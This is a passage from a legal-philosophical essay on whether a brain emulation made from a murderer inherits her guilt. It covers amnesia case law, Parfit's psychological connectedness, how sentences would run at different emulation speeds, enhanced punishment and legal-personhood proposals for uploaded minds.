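Suppose the scan takes place on 8 March, as in Variant A, but the emulation remembers nothing of the murder. The scanner may have missed Ana's memories of the preceding few days, or she may have paid a technician to delete them. If the police asked about 1 March, this emulation would be as sincerely confused as the one in Variant D. But unlike that emulation, it was made from the brain of a woman who had already killed someone.

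Locke's memory test, read simply, clears both of them. He thought human law already agreed with him because it did not punish "the mad man for the sober man's actions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He knew, however, that courts punished drunkards who said they remembered nothing. He explained that judges reject this excuse because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence. With an emulation, engineers might be able to confirm from the file that the memory is missing, and Locke would then lose his reason for letting the court convict.

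On the modern psychological theory, however, the emulation is just as guilty without the memory, because losing one week of memories hardly affects its psychological continuity with Ana.

### What courts require instead of memory

In 1959 Guenter Podola was accused of murdering a police officer in London and faced the death penalty. His lawyer said he had lost his memory of everything up to the day after his arrest. The prosecution replied that he was faking for "the strongest motive in the world", according to *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

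The jury decided that Podola's amnesia was not genuine. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even a genuine loss of memory would not by itself have prevented a trial, according to the case summary *Regina v Podola*. The court required that a defendant be able to plead, know of the right to challenge jurors and understand the case as it proceeds. The defence had to prove any unfitness on the balance of probabilities. Podola was fit by the court's standard and was hanged.

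B. J. Brown's case note *R. v. Podola* (1960) attacks the decision. Brown argues that a defendant with amnesia can follow a trial only as a spectator can, and cannot tell the defence lawyers what happened. He imagines a motorist who was forced to drive recklessly but, because of a concussion, can no longer say so. The prosecution had warned that if amnesia were enough, every drunk who forgot the night before would be unfit for trial. Brown thought few defendants would claim to be unfit on this ground, because a finding of unfitness could mean detention for life.

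American courts have done more to meet Brown's objection. In *Wilson v. United States* (1968), a case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the defendant had fractured his skull when a stolen car crashed during a police chase after two robberies. He was unconscious for three weeks, and the government conceded that he had permanently lost his memory of the robberies. The court held that he could still be tried if he could consult his lawyer and understand the proceedings, but it told the trial judge to examine afterwards whether the amnesia had made the trial unfair.

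The judge had to consider how far the amnesia had limited the defendant's testimony and his help to his lawyer, whether other evidence could fill the gap, how much the government had helped to fill it, and how strong the government's case was. If there was a substantial possibility that the defendant could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge should presume that he would have done so. The court would set aside a conviction that failed this review, and would dismiss the charges if a retrial could not cure the unfairness.

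The court in *United States v. Swanson* (1978) noted that no court that had considered the question had held that amnesia alone makes a defendant unfit for trial. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* reports that another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, declined to adopt *Wilson*'s two-step approach but uses similar factors, including whether the amnesia is temporary or permanent.

That factor could be important for an emulation. Wilson's memories were permanently lost, but the clinic may still have Ana's unedited scan. The defence might want the memory restored if it could show that the rival attacked first. If the emulation refused, the court would have to decide whether restoring the memory by force amounts to extracting a confession. The prosecutor might instead ask to run the unedited scan as a witness, which would create a second defendant.

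The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) concerned punishment rather than trial. Vernon Madison had killed a police officer in 1985 and was on death row when several strokes left him with dementia. He said he could no longer remember the crime. The Court held that the Constitution does not forbid executing a prisoner merely because he has forgotten his crime, but does require that he have a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. Memory loss can still matter if, together with other impairments, it prevents that understanding. The Court sent the case back to Alabama's courts to apply this test.

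Justice Kagan's opinion compares the prisoner to someone who has forgotten their first day of school. If your mother told you that the school sent you home for hitting a classmate, you would easily understand the story. Ana's emulation could understand the story of the murder in the same way, so its amnesia alone would not meet the Court's standard for stopping a punishment. But the comparison assumes that you are the child who hit the classmate. An emulation might understand why the state wants to punish Ana and still deny being her.

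None of these courts had to decide whether a man who had forgotten a crime was the man who committed it, because each defendant still had the same body. Their rules govern when the state may try or punish an offender who has forgotten the crime. Those rules would help a prosecutor against the emulation with a missing week, if it is otherwise Ana, but not in Variant D, where the emulation has forgotten nothing.

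### When the offender has changed

Psychological continuity can last a lifetime even if a person in old age has few direct psychological links to their younger self. Parfit calls these links psychological connectedness.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggests that a convict may deserve less punishment if he is less closely connected to himself at the time of the crime, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. His example is a ninety-year-old man, a worthy winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, although the crime was serious.

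The example is persuasive partly because other facts also favour the old man: he has done great good, he confessed, and nobody died. Courts are less forgiving of worse crimes. In 2022 a German court convicted a 97-year-old woman of assisting in thousands of murders when she was a teenage secretary at the Stutthof concentration camp, although it gave her only a suspended sentence.

Parfit compares an offender's later self to an accomplice, whose deserved punishment depends on how complicit he was. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a later self can't have helped with the crime as an accomplice does, because it appears only when the crime is over. Gediminas Šataitis (2025) replies in *D. Parfito reduktyvizmo iššūkiai baudžiamosios teisės teorijoms* ("The challenges of Parfit's reductionism to theories of criminal law") that the later self still controls some of the consequences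 and could give up the proceeds or repair the harm. Such control seems a weak basis for a murder sentence, since a repentant emulation that compensated the victim's family would be guilty of very little.

His other reply, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is better. It is that treating later selves as literally different people is a mistake. The young man's act is the old man's own to the extent that the two are connected, so there is no need to find the old man a separate part in the crime.

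Other philosophers accept that connectedness matters but dispute how. Walter Glannon argues that responsibility needs so little connectedness that having less of it does not usually reduce responsibility. Andrew Khoury thinks the only connections that count are those that make up the motives behind the act. On his view, it would matter whether Ana kept her jealousy, but not whether she kept her childhood memories and her taste in music. Parfit himself lists responsibility among the relations that people can rationally think less important when those relations hold to a lesser degree, but this does not show that everyone must think so.

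The moderate claim makes little difference at first, because on its first day an emulation is about as closely connected to the murderer as Ana would have been the next morning. The claim could become important after the emulation has run for years. Time in storage does not weaken the connection, because an emulation that spends thirty years as an unused file wakes up with the same jealousy and plans it had on 8 March.

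### Punishment after long delays

Most limitation periods run on calendar time. Parfit suggested that the weakening of psychological connections between an offender and their later self might be one reason for having them. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* (2018), Christian Mott ran five online studies, with 1,288 participants in total, to test whether ordinary people think this way.

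In a study by Mott, 275 people read about John, who drives home drunk without hitting anything. The police find a video of it between one day and thirty years later. The longer the delay, the less participants agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him. The standardised effect was −0.32, so delay accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their answers. Participants also thought John was less connected to his earlier self after a longer delay, and this partly explained the result. Whether they thought he had earned the right to stop worrying about arrest predicted their answers more strongly. Once Mott took both judgments into account, delay had no significant effect of its own.

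Another 277 people judged whether a friend was right to criticise John severely for the same offence, and they too became more lenient with time. This suggests that the leniency does not come only from legal concerns such as stale evidence.

The remaining studies kept the delay fixed and varied whether John changed. He shoplifts an MP3 player in his first year of college, when he is either a punk or a jock. By graduation he has either stayed the same or switched to the other group, and the theft comes to light four years later. Participants were less willing to criticise or punish him if he had switched, and their judgments of connectedness explained all of the effect on punishment. In the last study, Mott also asked whether John had become a better person. People thought a punk who became a jock had improved, but this did not explain their leniency.

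These results support Parfit's claim as a description of how people think, but they don't show that people are right to think that way. They are also a poor guide to Ana's case because Mott deliberately used minor crimes. Mott points out that people might see murder as so central to who someone is that a change of friends or the passing of time would hardly matter.

Mott's first study could not separate a person's connection to the criminal from the age of the crime, but a stored emulation would. After thirty years as a file, it would still be fully connected to the murderer, which favours punishment, even though the crime would be thirty years old. People who care about a right to stop worrying might still want to spare it, although, unlike John, it would have had no time to worry.

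### Editing away guilt

If a change of character can reduce desert, Ana could try to change hers on purpose by having the clinic delete her memory of the murder, remove her jealousy, or both.

Theories differ on which edit would reduce Ana's guilt. On Locke's test, it would be deleting her memory of the killing. On Parfit's moderate claim, losing one memory would barely reduce the number of psychological connections, so she would have to change a great deal to lose much of her guilt. On Khoury's view, she could remove only the motives behind the killing and keep nearly all of herself. The fewer connections a theory counts as relevant to guilt, the less Ana would have to change to escape it.

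Parfit thinks the psychological connections that may support desert also give people reason to care about their own futures, so an edit large enough to work on his view would also weaken that reason. Šataitis makes a related point about courts that might one day reform offenders with drugs or other brain interventions. If such a treatment destroyed most of the connections, he argues, someone who accepts Parfit's view of persons would have to regard it as a death sentence for the present self. The same would be true if Ana ordered the treatment herself, so she would escape punishment only to the extent that she failed to survive.

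Most people might not see a smaller improvement that way. Mott describes experiments by Kevin Tobia in which participants were more willing to say a man was still the same person after he changed for the better than after he changed for the worse. People might therefore recognise Ana more readily as herself if her temper were removed than if she were made crueller. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes a growing body of evidence that people connect identity more closely with moral character than with memory, although critics say the researchers confuse identity with similarity.

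Choosing the edit could itself be wrong. The dissenting judge in *Wilson* thought the trial unfair partly because the defendant had not caused his amnesia voluntarily. The judge quoted a definition from a law journal, under which amnesia is voluntary only if someone acts intending to destroy a memory, or at least knowing that this will probably happen. An offender who pays to have a memory deleted plainly meets that definition, so even a judge who sympathised with Wilson could refuse to halt the trial.

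A prosecutor might also charge her with destroying evidence, particularly if the memory was stored in a file that police could have seized. But that offence usually carries a much shorter sentence than murder, so many killers would gladly accept it in place of a murder sentence. It would also matter who chose to remove the memory. If Ana gave the order before her scan, the emulation woke up already edited and had made no decision.

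Blaming the edited emulation for the edit raises a deeper problem. Suppose the edit changed the emulation so much that it no longer deserves punishment for the murder. It is then about as weakly connected to the woman who ordered the edit as to the woman who killed the rival, since she did both within a week. If a weak connection excuses the emulation from blame for the murder, it should excuse it from blame for the edit too. Anyone who blames the emulation for the edit but not for the murder must explain the difference.

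A legislature could avoid this puzzle by refusing to let defendants rely on changes they made to escape punishment. Such a rule would remove most of the incentive to make those changes. As Mott notes, almost every US state similarly pauses the limitation period while a suspect is outside the state, probably because people feel that offenders should not escape by running away. But a suspect who returns from another state is still the person who fled, while an edited emulation may barely resemble the person who chose the edits. If Parfit's moderate claim is true, a court applying the rule could imprison an emulation that no longer deserves it.

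## What would a sentence on an emulation consist of?

Suppose a court convicts the emulation in Variant A of murder, and the judge imposes the usual 20 years. A human would experience all 20 years, but an emulation could run faster or slower than a brain, so the same sentence might feel like a week or millions of years.

### Which clock should the sentence follow?

On a fast computer, an emulation would think faster and the outside world would appear to slow down. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, call the pace of such a mind its subjective rate of time. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation would have about 17 minutes of mental life in one second of clock time. It would really think more thoughts per hour, whereas a person on a stimulant may misjudge an hour as two, though the drug probably barely changes the brain's basic speed.

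| Speed of the emulation | Clock time needed for 20 subjective years | Subjective time in 20 clock years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of normal | 20,000 years | about a week |
| Normal | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 times normal | about a week | 20,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times normal | about 10 minutes | 20 million years |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation's prison sentence should be measured in objective or subjective years. They formulate, but do not argue for, the principle that subjective duration counts whenever the length of an experience matters in itself.

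That seems right for desert, at least as an upper limit. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, Kolber (2009) imagines a sadistic warden who makes inmates more anxious by adding something to the prison water. Kolber argues that we would have no moral grounds to object if the inmates' experience were irrelevant to how severe their punishment is. A warden who could change an emulation's speed could make a 20-year sentence feel like 20,000 years without changing the judge's order.

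Other scholars think Kolber gives experience too much weight. Markel and Flanders's *Bentham on Stilts* (2010) denies that differences in how prisoners experience punishment matter much to retributive justice. Simons's *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment* (2009) argues that a sentence should mainly reflect objective losses, such as liberty, work and family life. But these disputes are about prisoners who suffer differently over the same number of years, whereas an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed spends more years of its life in a cell. Someone who measures punishment by lost liberty could therefore object to the extra years too.

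Simons also imagines a machine that, in five minutes, gives an offender the illusion of having spent ten years in prison. He thinks most people would feel that the punishment was inadequate. The closest equivalent for an emulation would be inserting false memories of a prison term. A fast emulation would actually spend the years waiting, thinking and making decisions, so its sentence would not be an illusion. It would still avoid some of the usual losses, because after 20 subjective years its friends and relatives would be only a week older.

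Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that subjective time matters at all to how bad a pain is. The usual argument that it does matter uses a thought experiment about digital copies of one woman's life, some of which finish in under an hour while others take decades. Each copy has the same experiences and cannot tell how fast it is running, so it seems each life must feel equally good or bad overall.

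Mogensen replies that we can call these lives indistinguishable only after deciding which moments of one to compare with which moments of another. Matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. Allowing any matching at all would make some pains indistinguishable even when one is worse. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. Every moment of the longer pain has an exact match in the shorter one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

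If Mogensen is right, a week of misery at high speed might be no worse than an ordinary week of equally intense misery. But his argument is about pain, and prison also takes away years in which someone could have done other things. A state that wrongly ignored subjective time could impose 20,000 years of suffering, so it would be safer to count subjective years when setting the maximum sentence.

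The other purposes of punishment suggest different ways to measure a sentence. Deterrence depends on what offenders expect, and someone who expects to live through 20 years in a cell has reason to fear it at any speed. Public protection depends on clock time. At 1,000 times normal speed, Ana's emulation would be free about a week after sentencing, although it would have had 20 subjective years to calm down. If the prison instead ran it at a thousandth of normal speed, the public would be protected from it for 20 years, while the emulation would lose about a week of its own life and lose touch with everyone it knew.

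The simplest solution is to run the emulation at normal speed, so that each year it experiences lasts one calendar year. A statute could require this and let the prisoner ask for a different speed, but only if the change didn't undermine the purpose of the sentence.

### Roache's thousand-year sentence

*Enhanced punishment* (2013), by the philosopher Rebecca Roache, discusses running an uploaded offender a million times faster than normal, so that they could serve 1,000 years in about eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation. Roache wrote it after a British court convicted the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and murdered. She called their minimum sentences of 30 years "almost laughably inadequate". She also listed other ways technology might make punishment more severe, such as longer lifespans and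 drugs that distort the sense of time.

Roache doubted that anyone would ever resolve the questions about identity well enough to use uploading this way. In March 2014, an interview in Aeon magazine with her and two colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen, brought the idea to newspapers around the world. Roache then made clear in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these methods.

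Roache (2014), in *More cyborg justice*, discusses a problem for people who believe criminals deserve punishment in proportion to their crimes. The law forbids inhumane punishment, so the worst crimes may never be punished proportionally. Roache first thought these people would have to support using technology to make prison harsher if it could do so without making prison inhumane. She later found it unclear how such changes affect severity or where inhumane treatment begins.

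In The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman called the idea a "cartoon supervillain proposal" and accused Roache of presenting advocacy as neutral analysis. Roache replied that considering the ethics of an idea doesn't mean endorsing it. That is fair, but her first post began by calling a real sentence too light, and she later admitted that the post was more emotional than her usual writing. David Wallace commented under the post that whips and racks could already make punishment harsher. He argued that Britain doesn't use them because it thinks that much suffering is wrong even for people who have inflicted as much themselves, so new technology makes little difference to the argument.

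The *Black Mirror* television episode "White Christmas" (2014) shows how such a power might be abused. Police put a digital copy of a murder suspect, Joe, in a simulated cabin, where he spends what feels like five years with another man. The copy eventually confesses to him, and the police use the confession to convict the original Joe. An officer then sets the copy to experience 1,000 years a minute, or 60,000 years an hour, and leaves a Christmas song on repeat. No court has sentenced the copy, and the original Joe is available to serve his own sentence.

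### Torture and cruel punishment

If a court convicts the emulation because it is Ana, the state can hardly deny it the protections Ana would have had. The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading punishment. No court has decided how either rule applies to a mind that someone can speed up or slow down.

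Luke Davies, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), argues that a thousand-year sentence would be a form of torture. He worries especially about speeding up a mind while the world around it stays slow, because prisoners would be left alone with their thoughts. A simulated prison could provide books and scenery at the prisoner's speed, but not human company. At 1,000 times normal speed, an hour's visit from Ana's sister would last almost six weeks for the emulation, with long silences between her words.

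The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. A lone emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience 15 days in about 22 minutes. If the rule counts only clock days, the prison could isolate the emulation for more than 40 subjective years without breaking it. To prevent this, the prison could slow the emulation down or give it contact with staff or other inmates running at the same speed.

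Davies admits he has no principle for telling severe punishment from torture. He expects prisoners facing such long terms would no longer think their lives worth living. Sandberg replied in the comments that people usually adapt better than we expect, and Davies agreed to change his view if the evidence supported this. The definition in the UN Convention against Torture doesn't settle the matter either. It covers severe mental suffering that officials intentionally inflict as punishment, but excludes suffering that arises only from lawful sanctions. A government might claim that an accelerated sentence was lawful because a statute allowed it.

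Proportionality is another limit, though a weak one in the United States. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a term of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who stole three golf clubs. Even so, a judge who treated 20,000 subjective years as an ordinary 20-year sentence would ignore almost all the time the prisoner experienced.

### Pausing and deletion

A prison could also pause the emulation for 20 years. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller asking what happens if a computer stops for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. The experience might stretch over the whole period, or the subject might feel nothing. Standard models of digital computation count steps but don't measure how long each one takes, which suggests that the emulation would notice no gap between hearing its sentence and resuming 20 years later.

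Kolber and Simons agree that a burden can't be a punishment if the offender never notices it. The emulation would notice a pause only afterwards, when it found that its friends had grown old or died. Pausing would protect the public and impose a real loss, but it would be closer to exile than to prison. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Without such a right, an official could sentence an emulation to a short pause and never restart it.

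Deletion would amount to a death sentence only if no copy remained. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation can have a "partial death", in which someone destroys it and restores it from a backup that lacks its most recent memories. If the state deleted Ana's emulation but kept yesterday's backup, the emulation would lose a day of memories. To execute it, the state would have to find and destroy every copy, including the clinic's original scan. If officials kept a sealed copy in case the conviction was wrong, they would not have executed the emulation.

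*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) raises the question of whether deleting an emulated person's file would be murder. A court that had convicted the emulation as a person could not treat this as merely deleting a file. Countries that have abolished the death penalty would have to rule out deletion, even though it could be painless. As Simons explains, painlessness would not make it a light sentence, because death takes away all the objective benefits of life, even from someone who isn't afraid to die.

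### Editing as rehabilitation

Rehabilitation could be much quicker if a technician could remove Ana's murderous jealousy directly. In an interview excerpt published by Gizmodo, Roache asks whether it might be more humane to alter offenders' brains and set them free than to lock them up for much of their lives. But she points out that prisoners keep the freedom to believe what they want, which a forced edit could take away.

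In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court let prisons give antipsychotic drugs to a seriously mentally ill inmate against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Ana's emulation is sane, so that ruling would not cover an edit to its character. The edit might also do more damage than a drug, since jealousy may be connected to its attachments to other people. Engineers could test the edit on a copy first, but the copy would also be conscious, and they would be experimenting on it without its consent.

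Roache imagines a less drastic option, a drug that makes an offender feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime. She suggests that offenders might choose between the drug and a long prison term. An emulation could be offered a similar choice between an edit and prison, although someone facing 20 years in a cell might agree to almost anything. Roache also asks whether artificial remorse would be as good as remorse that offenders reach on their own. It might protect the public equally well if it lasted. Someone who thinks punishment should lead offenders to understand what they did would have more reason to object, unless the edit only helped the emulation see facts it had been avoiding.

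### Keeping a copyable mind in prison

If someone copied an emulation out of prison, the original file would stay where it was, so there would be no empty cell and a head count would show no one missing. The original would still be serving its 20-year sentence while the copy, another person with the same memories up to the moment of copying, was free. The copy could then copy itself, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that a population of digital minds could double within minutes or hours.

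The prison would therefore have to control the file as well as the inmate. It could run the emulation on a computer with no outside connection, require two officials to approve any copy, and let visitors communicate only through a screen. These measures would still fail if Ana had hidden a backup before her arrest. A friend could start the backup while the first emulation was in prison, and police would then need to find a second person who might also deserve the full term.

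The inmate also needs protection from the prison. Guards who could copy it might interrogate one copy after another until one said something useful, then delete them all. An outside inspector's log of every copy, pause and change of speed would be as important as the record of who enters a cell in an ordinary prison.

### Credit for time already served

Suppose a court sentences the biological Ana to 20 years, and a destructive scan produces one emulation after she has served 15. If the emulation is Ana, it has five years left to serve. In *North Carolina v. Pearce* (1969), the Supreme Court held that when a court sentences someone again for the same offence, it must give full credit for punishment already served. The principle seems to apply at least as strongly when the original sentence is still being served.

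The result should be the same if the emulation is somebody else who has inherited Ana's guilt. A prosecutor who says that psychological continuity passes on guilt for the murder has no obvious reason to deny that it also passes on credit for the 15 years she served, since the emulation remembers both. Deleting its memories of prison should not cancel the credit, because courts do not let offenders off merely for forgetting their crimes. An emulation from an older scan would get credit only for the years Ana had served before the scan.

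Time in custody before the trial could be harder to count. If the police held the emulation for one month at 100 times normal speed while they prepared the case, it would spend more than eight subjective years in custody. A court that subtracted only one month from a 20-year term would ignore most of that detention, so credit for pretrial custody should be measured on the same clock as the sentence.

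A life sentence raises a different problem, since it is supposed to last until the prisoner dies. Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa prisoner serving life for murder, argued that he had completed his sentence when his heart stopped and doctors revived him. In *Schreiber v. State* (2019), the Iowa Court of Appeals held that he was either alive and had to stay in prison, or dead, in which case his appeal was moot. Similar reasoning would apply to a life prisoner's emulation. If the prisoner survived the scan as the emulation, the sentence continues. If the prisoner died, the sentence ends, as it ordinarily does on death, but the emulation cannot claim to be the prisoner.

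If the sentence continues, it might last for centuries. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* observes that life sentences become harsher as people live longer, and an emulation might never die of old age. Sandberg noted in the discussion of Davies's post that longer lives would also make very long fixed terms harsher, because prisoners would survive to serve them in full. In *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that life prisoners must have some prospect of release and a way to have their sentences reviewed. An emulation would need that review even more than a human prisoner. A court could also replace its life term with a fixed term equal to the original's life expectancy at sentencing.

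### Does losing the brain count as punishment?

The destruction of Ana's body in the scan would not count as part of her emulation's sentence, even if Ana's lawyer argued that the emulation had already suffered heavily, because Ana chose the scan and no authority imposed it as a penalty. Similarly, a burglar who breaks a leg while running from the police has suffered because of the crime, but the injury is not part of the sentence. Simons holds that if a drunk driver accidentally kills his own child, the state need not reduce his punishment to make up for that loss. A judge could still show mercy if the emulation missed having a body so badly that prison would be unusually hard for it.

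Arguing instead that the scan was as bad as an execution would not support a shorter sentence. If the scan killed Ana and she no longer exists, the lawyer should be seeking the emulation's acquittal. If she survived, she lost her body but not her life, so the scan was not as bad as an execution.

If the state ordered the scan so that it could run the offender's mind in a computer, as in the scheme Roache considered, the loss of the body would be part of the punishment. And if a person is a living body or brain, the state would have executed the offender and then imprisoned someone else.

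## What have legal scholars proposed?

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fit emulations into the law, but few have asked whether an emulation should answer for crimes its original committed before the scan. Anders Sandberg discussed that question on a mailing list in 1997. Most later legal writing deals with who gets the original's property, whether an emulation can make contracts, and what happens if it commits a crime itself. In *Are Bits Life, While Death Is Just a Mere Beginning*, for instance, Szpyt considers what death would mean in civil law if people could upload their minds. Still, a scheme that settles whether an emulation is a new person usually has implications for its responsibility for the original's crimes.

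### The same person or a grown-up descendant

In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) considers treating an emulation as property, as something like human remains, as a being with some protections but no personhood, or as a full human person. Muzyka's case for full personhood starts with the claim that if a prosthetic arm counts as part of someone's body, a prosthetic brain could still contain a human being.

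If the law treats the emulation of a dying person as that same person, the emulation takes over "all his rights, fortune and debts", and there is no estate to divide. Muzyka does not include guilt in this list. But if the emulation keeps the debts because it is the same person, it is also the person who committed the crimes, so this model would probably make the emulation in Variant A liable for the murder.

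When the original lives on, Muzyka sees three possible arrangements. The scan's owner could keep the emulation paused until the original dies. Or the original could act as its guardian for three to five years and co-sign most of what it does, after which the emulation would become a separate adult. Muzyka sees a flaw in this, because the emulation of a five-year-old could become an adult when the child was only ten. In the third arrangement, the emulation would be a separate adult from the start, with its own first name and the original's surname. The law would treat it as the original's fully grown descendant, responsible for what it does but with no share in the original's copyrights or seat on a company board.

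Under the descendant model, the emulation in Variant B is clearly not guilty, since nobody is guilty of what a parent did before they were born. The paused emulation is a more awkward case, because it would become guilty only when Ana died. Psychological sequentialism has the same odd result.

Muzyka left criminal liability for a later article. In *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014), a journal paper submitted a month before the essay appeared, Muzyka also approaches the subject by asking what would follow from granting such beings personhood rights.

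### A birth certificate or a cancelled death certificate

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who founded the Terasem Movement, thinks a person is their consciousness, whatever body or computer it runs on. *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (Rothblatt, 2012) describes two ways the law could treat someone revived after legal death. The revived version "could be deemed to be a new person", born inside a computer and entitled to a birth certificate. Or a court could retroactively cancel the death certificate, on the ground that the person had never really died. Rothblatt compares the revived person in this second case to a patient with a mechanical heart, who is still alive.

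She does not discuss crimes, but in Ana's case the choice could mean 20 years in prison. If the emulation was legally born on 8 March, it could not have killed anyone on 1 March. If a court instead declared that Ana had never died, her death would not have ended the case against her, and a prosecutor could resume it. The emulation would therefore ask for a birth certificate, and the prosecutor would ask the court to cancel the death certificate.

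Neither document should decide whether the emulation is guilty, because official records of death can be wrong. In 2013 Donald Miller appeared in an Ohio court to ask a judge to cancel the ruling that he was dead. The judge refused because state law allowed only three years to cancel such a ruling. If Miller had committed a crime before he disappeared, nobody would have thought the ruling made him innocent.

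Rothblatt expects that several versions of a person would usually want to share one legal identity. She rejects the objection that they would soon become different people, since even a single brain contains conflicting thoughts and feelings. A version that wanted to separate could go to court with psychologists' evidence that it had become different enough to count as a new person. One version could also ask to be free of another that was self-destructive, which she compares to no-fault divorce.

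If the cancelled death certificate leaves both emulations in Variant C with Ana's identity, both would presumably be guilty of the murder. But Rothblatt would need to add that versions who share a name and a bank account are still separately responsible for what they do after the copying, as the two Hitlers are in Walker's jaywalking example.

Her comparison with divorce suggests that a new legal identity should not by itself cancel the guilt of a version that separates after the murder, since divorce does not release spouses from debts they already owe jointly. Someone who thinks a change of character reduces guilt might still excuse that version, but because of its changed character rather than its new legal identity.

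### Arnim Zola's computer

Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues (2025), a group of law students at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, discuss an example very close to Variant A in *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer*, published in the Thai journal *Nitiparitat*. Zola, a villain in the film *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*, is a scientist who worked for the criminal organisation HYDRA before, during and after the Second World War. In 1972 he learns that he is dying and transfers his mind to a computer, and his body dies soon afterwards.

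The students ask whether the computer version would have the same rights as the original, and what should happen if an uploaded human commits a crime. They do not ask whether the computer version should be held responsible for what Zola did while he had a body.

The students approach the question of rights through three legal theorists. Otto von Gierke, a German jurist, thought associations were real beings with lives of their own, not just legal fictions. The students infer that the law could recognise a digital mind as it recognises a company. Lon Fuller, an American, held that laws should be general, which suggests applying them to uploaded people who can think and act, and amending any that don't fit. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen saw a legal person as simply a set of rights and duties, so on his view even a very intelligent digital mind has no legal standing until the law gives it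 some.

If, as Kelsen held, a legal person is a set of rights and duties, a legislature could include Ana's unserved sentence in the emulation's set. The sentence would then be legally valid, provided the constitution allowed it. But Kelsen separated law from morality, so we cannot use his theory to judge whether the sentence would be just.

Kanpai and colleagues conclude that Zola would not have a human's rights under present law. They add that even a statute could not truly subject him to the law, because he has no body, and that he could not compensate his victims. This is the weakest part of their argument. Companies have no bodies either, but they pay damages from their bank accounts, and a state that controls the computer could restrict the mind running on it.

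Other writers describe emulations that are not legal persons. JURIST (2021), a legal news service, discusses the television comedy *Upload*, in which customers of the company Horizen give up their personhood by accepting its terms of service. JURIST argues that California law would uphold these terms, and that uploads might have to work endlessly under threat of deletion. *The Law Of The Upload* (2024) uses the same series to examine three legal issues. Even if such a contract were valid, it could not protect Ana from prosecution, because the state would not be a party to it. But if the emulation were not a person, the state would have nobody to prosecute in Variant A.

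Kauppi's master's thesis on Finnish law, *The Use of "Uploaded Mind" Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent* (2021), treats an uploaded mind as a tool for making legal decisions when its living user is unavailable, somewhat like a power of attorney. The thesis does not discuss the user's earlier crimes, and it assumes that the user survives the scan. Under this approach, Ana would be the only murderer in Variant B, and the emulation would be at most a piece of evidence.

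### Shared responsibility among copies

The economist Robin Hanson describes a future society of emulations, or "ems", in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The summary of its chapter *Rules* includes several ideas about evidence but no rule on whether a copy inherits guilt. Courts could use an archived copy from just before an event to work out what an em knew and intended. If someone erased an em, its close copies could tell a court what it would have wanted. Police could also have a temporary copy search private data and then end, revealing only that it found no offence.

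A scan of Ana from 28 February could show whether she had planned the murder. But if investigators could not read the scan without running it, they would have to start a conscious person and question her about a crime she had not committed. Her answers might also expose her to a charge of attempted murder for what Ana had done before the scan.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closer to a rule about guilt, although they offer their propositions tentatively and do not fully endorse them. The law already holds people responsible for their past actions. Because related copies of an AI can be more alike than one human is at two distant times, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the copies "may have shared collective rights and responsibilities". They also think a person can survive as an emulation, much like waking from a coma. People who wake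 from comas remain responsible for earlier crimes, which suggests that the emulation in Variant A is guilty.

However, being closely related to the killer cannot be enough to share her guilt, because the innocent emulation in Variant D may be more like Ana when she kills in March than Ana herself will be at seventy.

The proposition also leaves unclear how emulations would share a prison sentence. Bostrom and Shulman give intellectual property and reputation as examples of what can be shared, and a group can hold either one jointly, but two emulations cannot serve one prison term jointly in the same way. For a 20-year sentence, the proposition could mean that each emulation must serve 20 years or that they must serve 20 years between them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so they would count two emulations running identically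 in prison as suffering twice as much as one.

They also argue that if the members of a group will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, threatening each member with punishment won't deter them, so the law might have to target the group's goals or its creators. This could apply to 1,000 emulations of Ana that cared only about one of them staying free. Their willingness to sacrifice themselves would be a reason to frustrate their plans, but not to think that each deserved more punishment.

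Another of their principles is that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. Under this principle, Ana's emulation should not be treated worse merely because it came from a scanner. The principle does not determine whether the emulation is guilty, because a murderer and the murderer's innocent twin also have the same moral status.

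### Counting AI agents

The most detailed legal work on minds that copy, split and merge is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (March 2026), aims to prevent future harm by holding the right people or programs liable for it. It does not discuss brain emulations or crimes committed before a scan.

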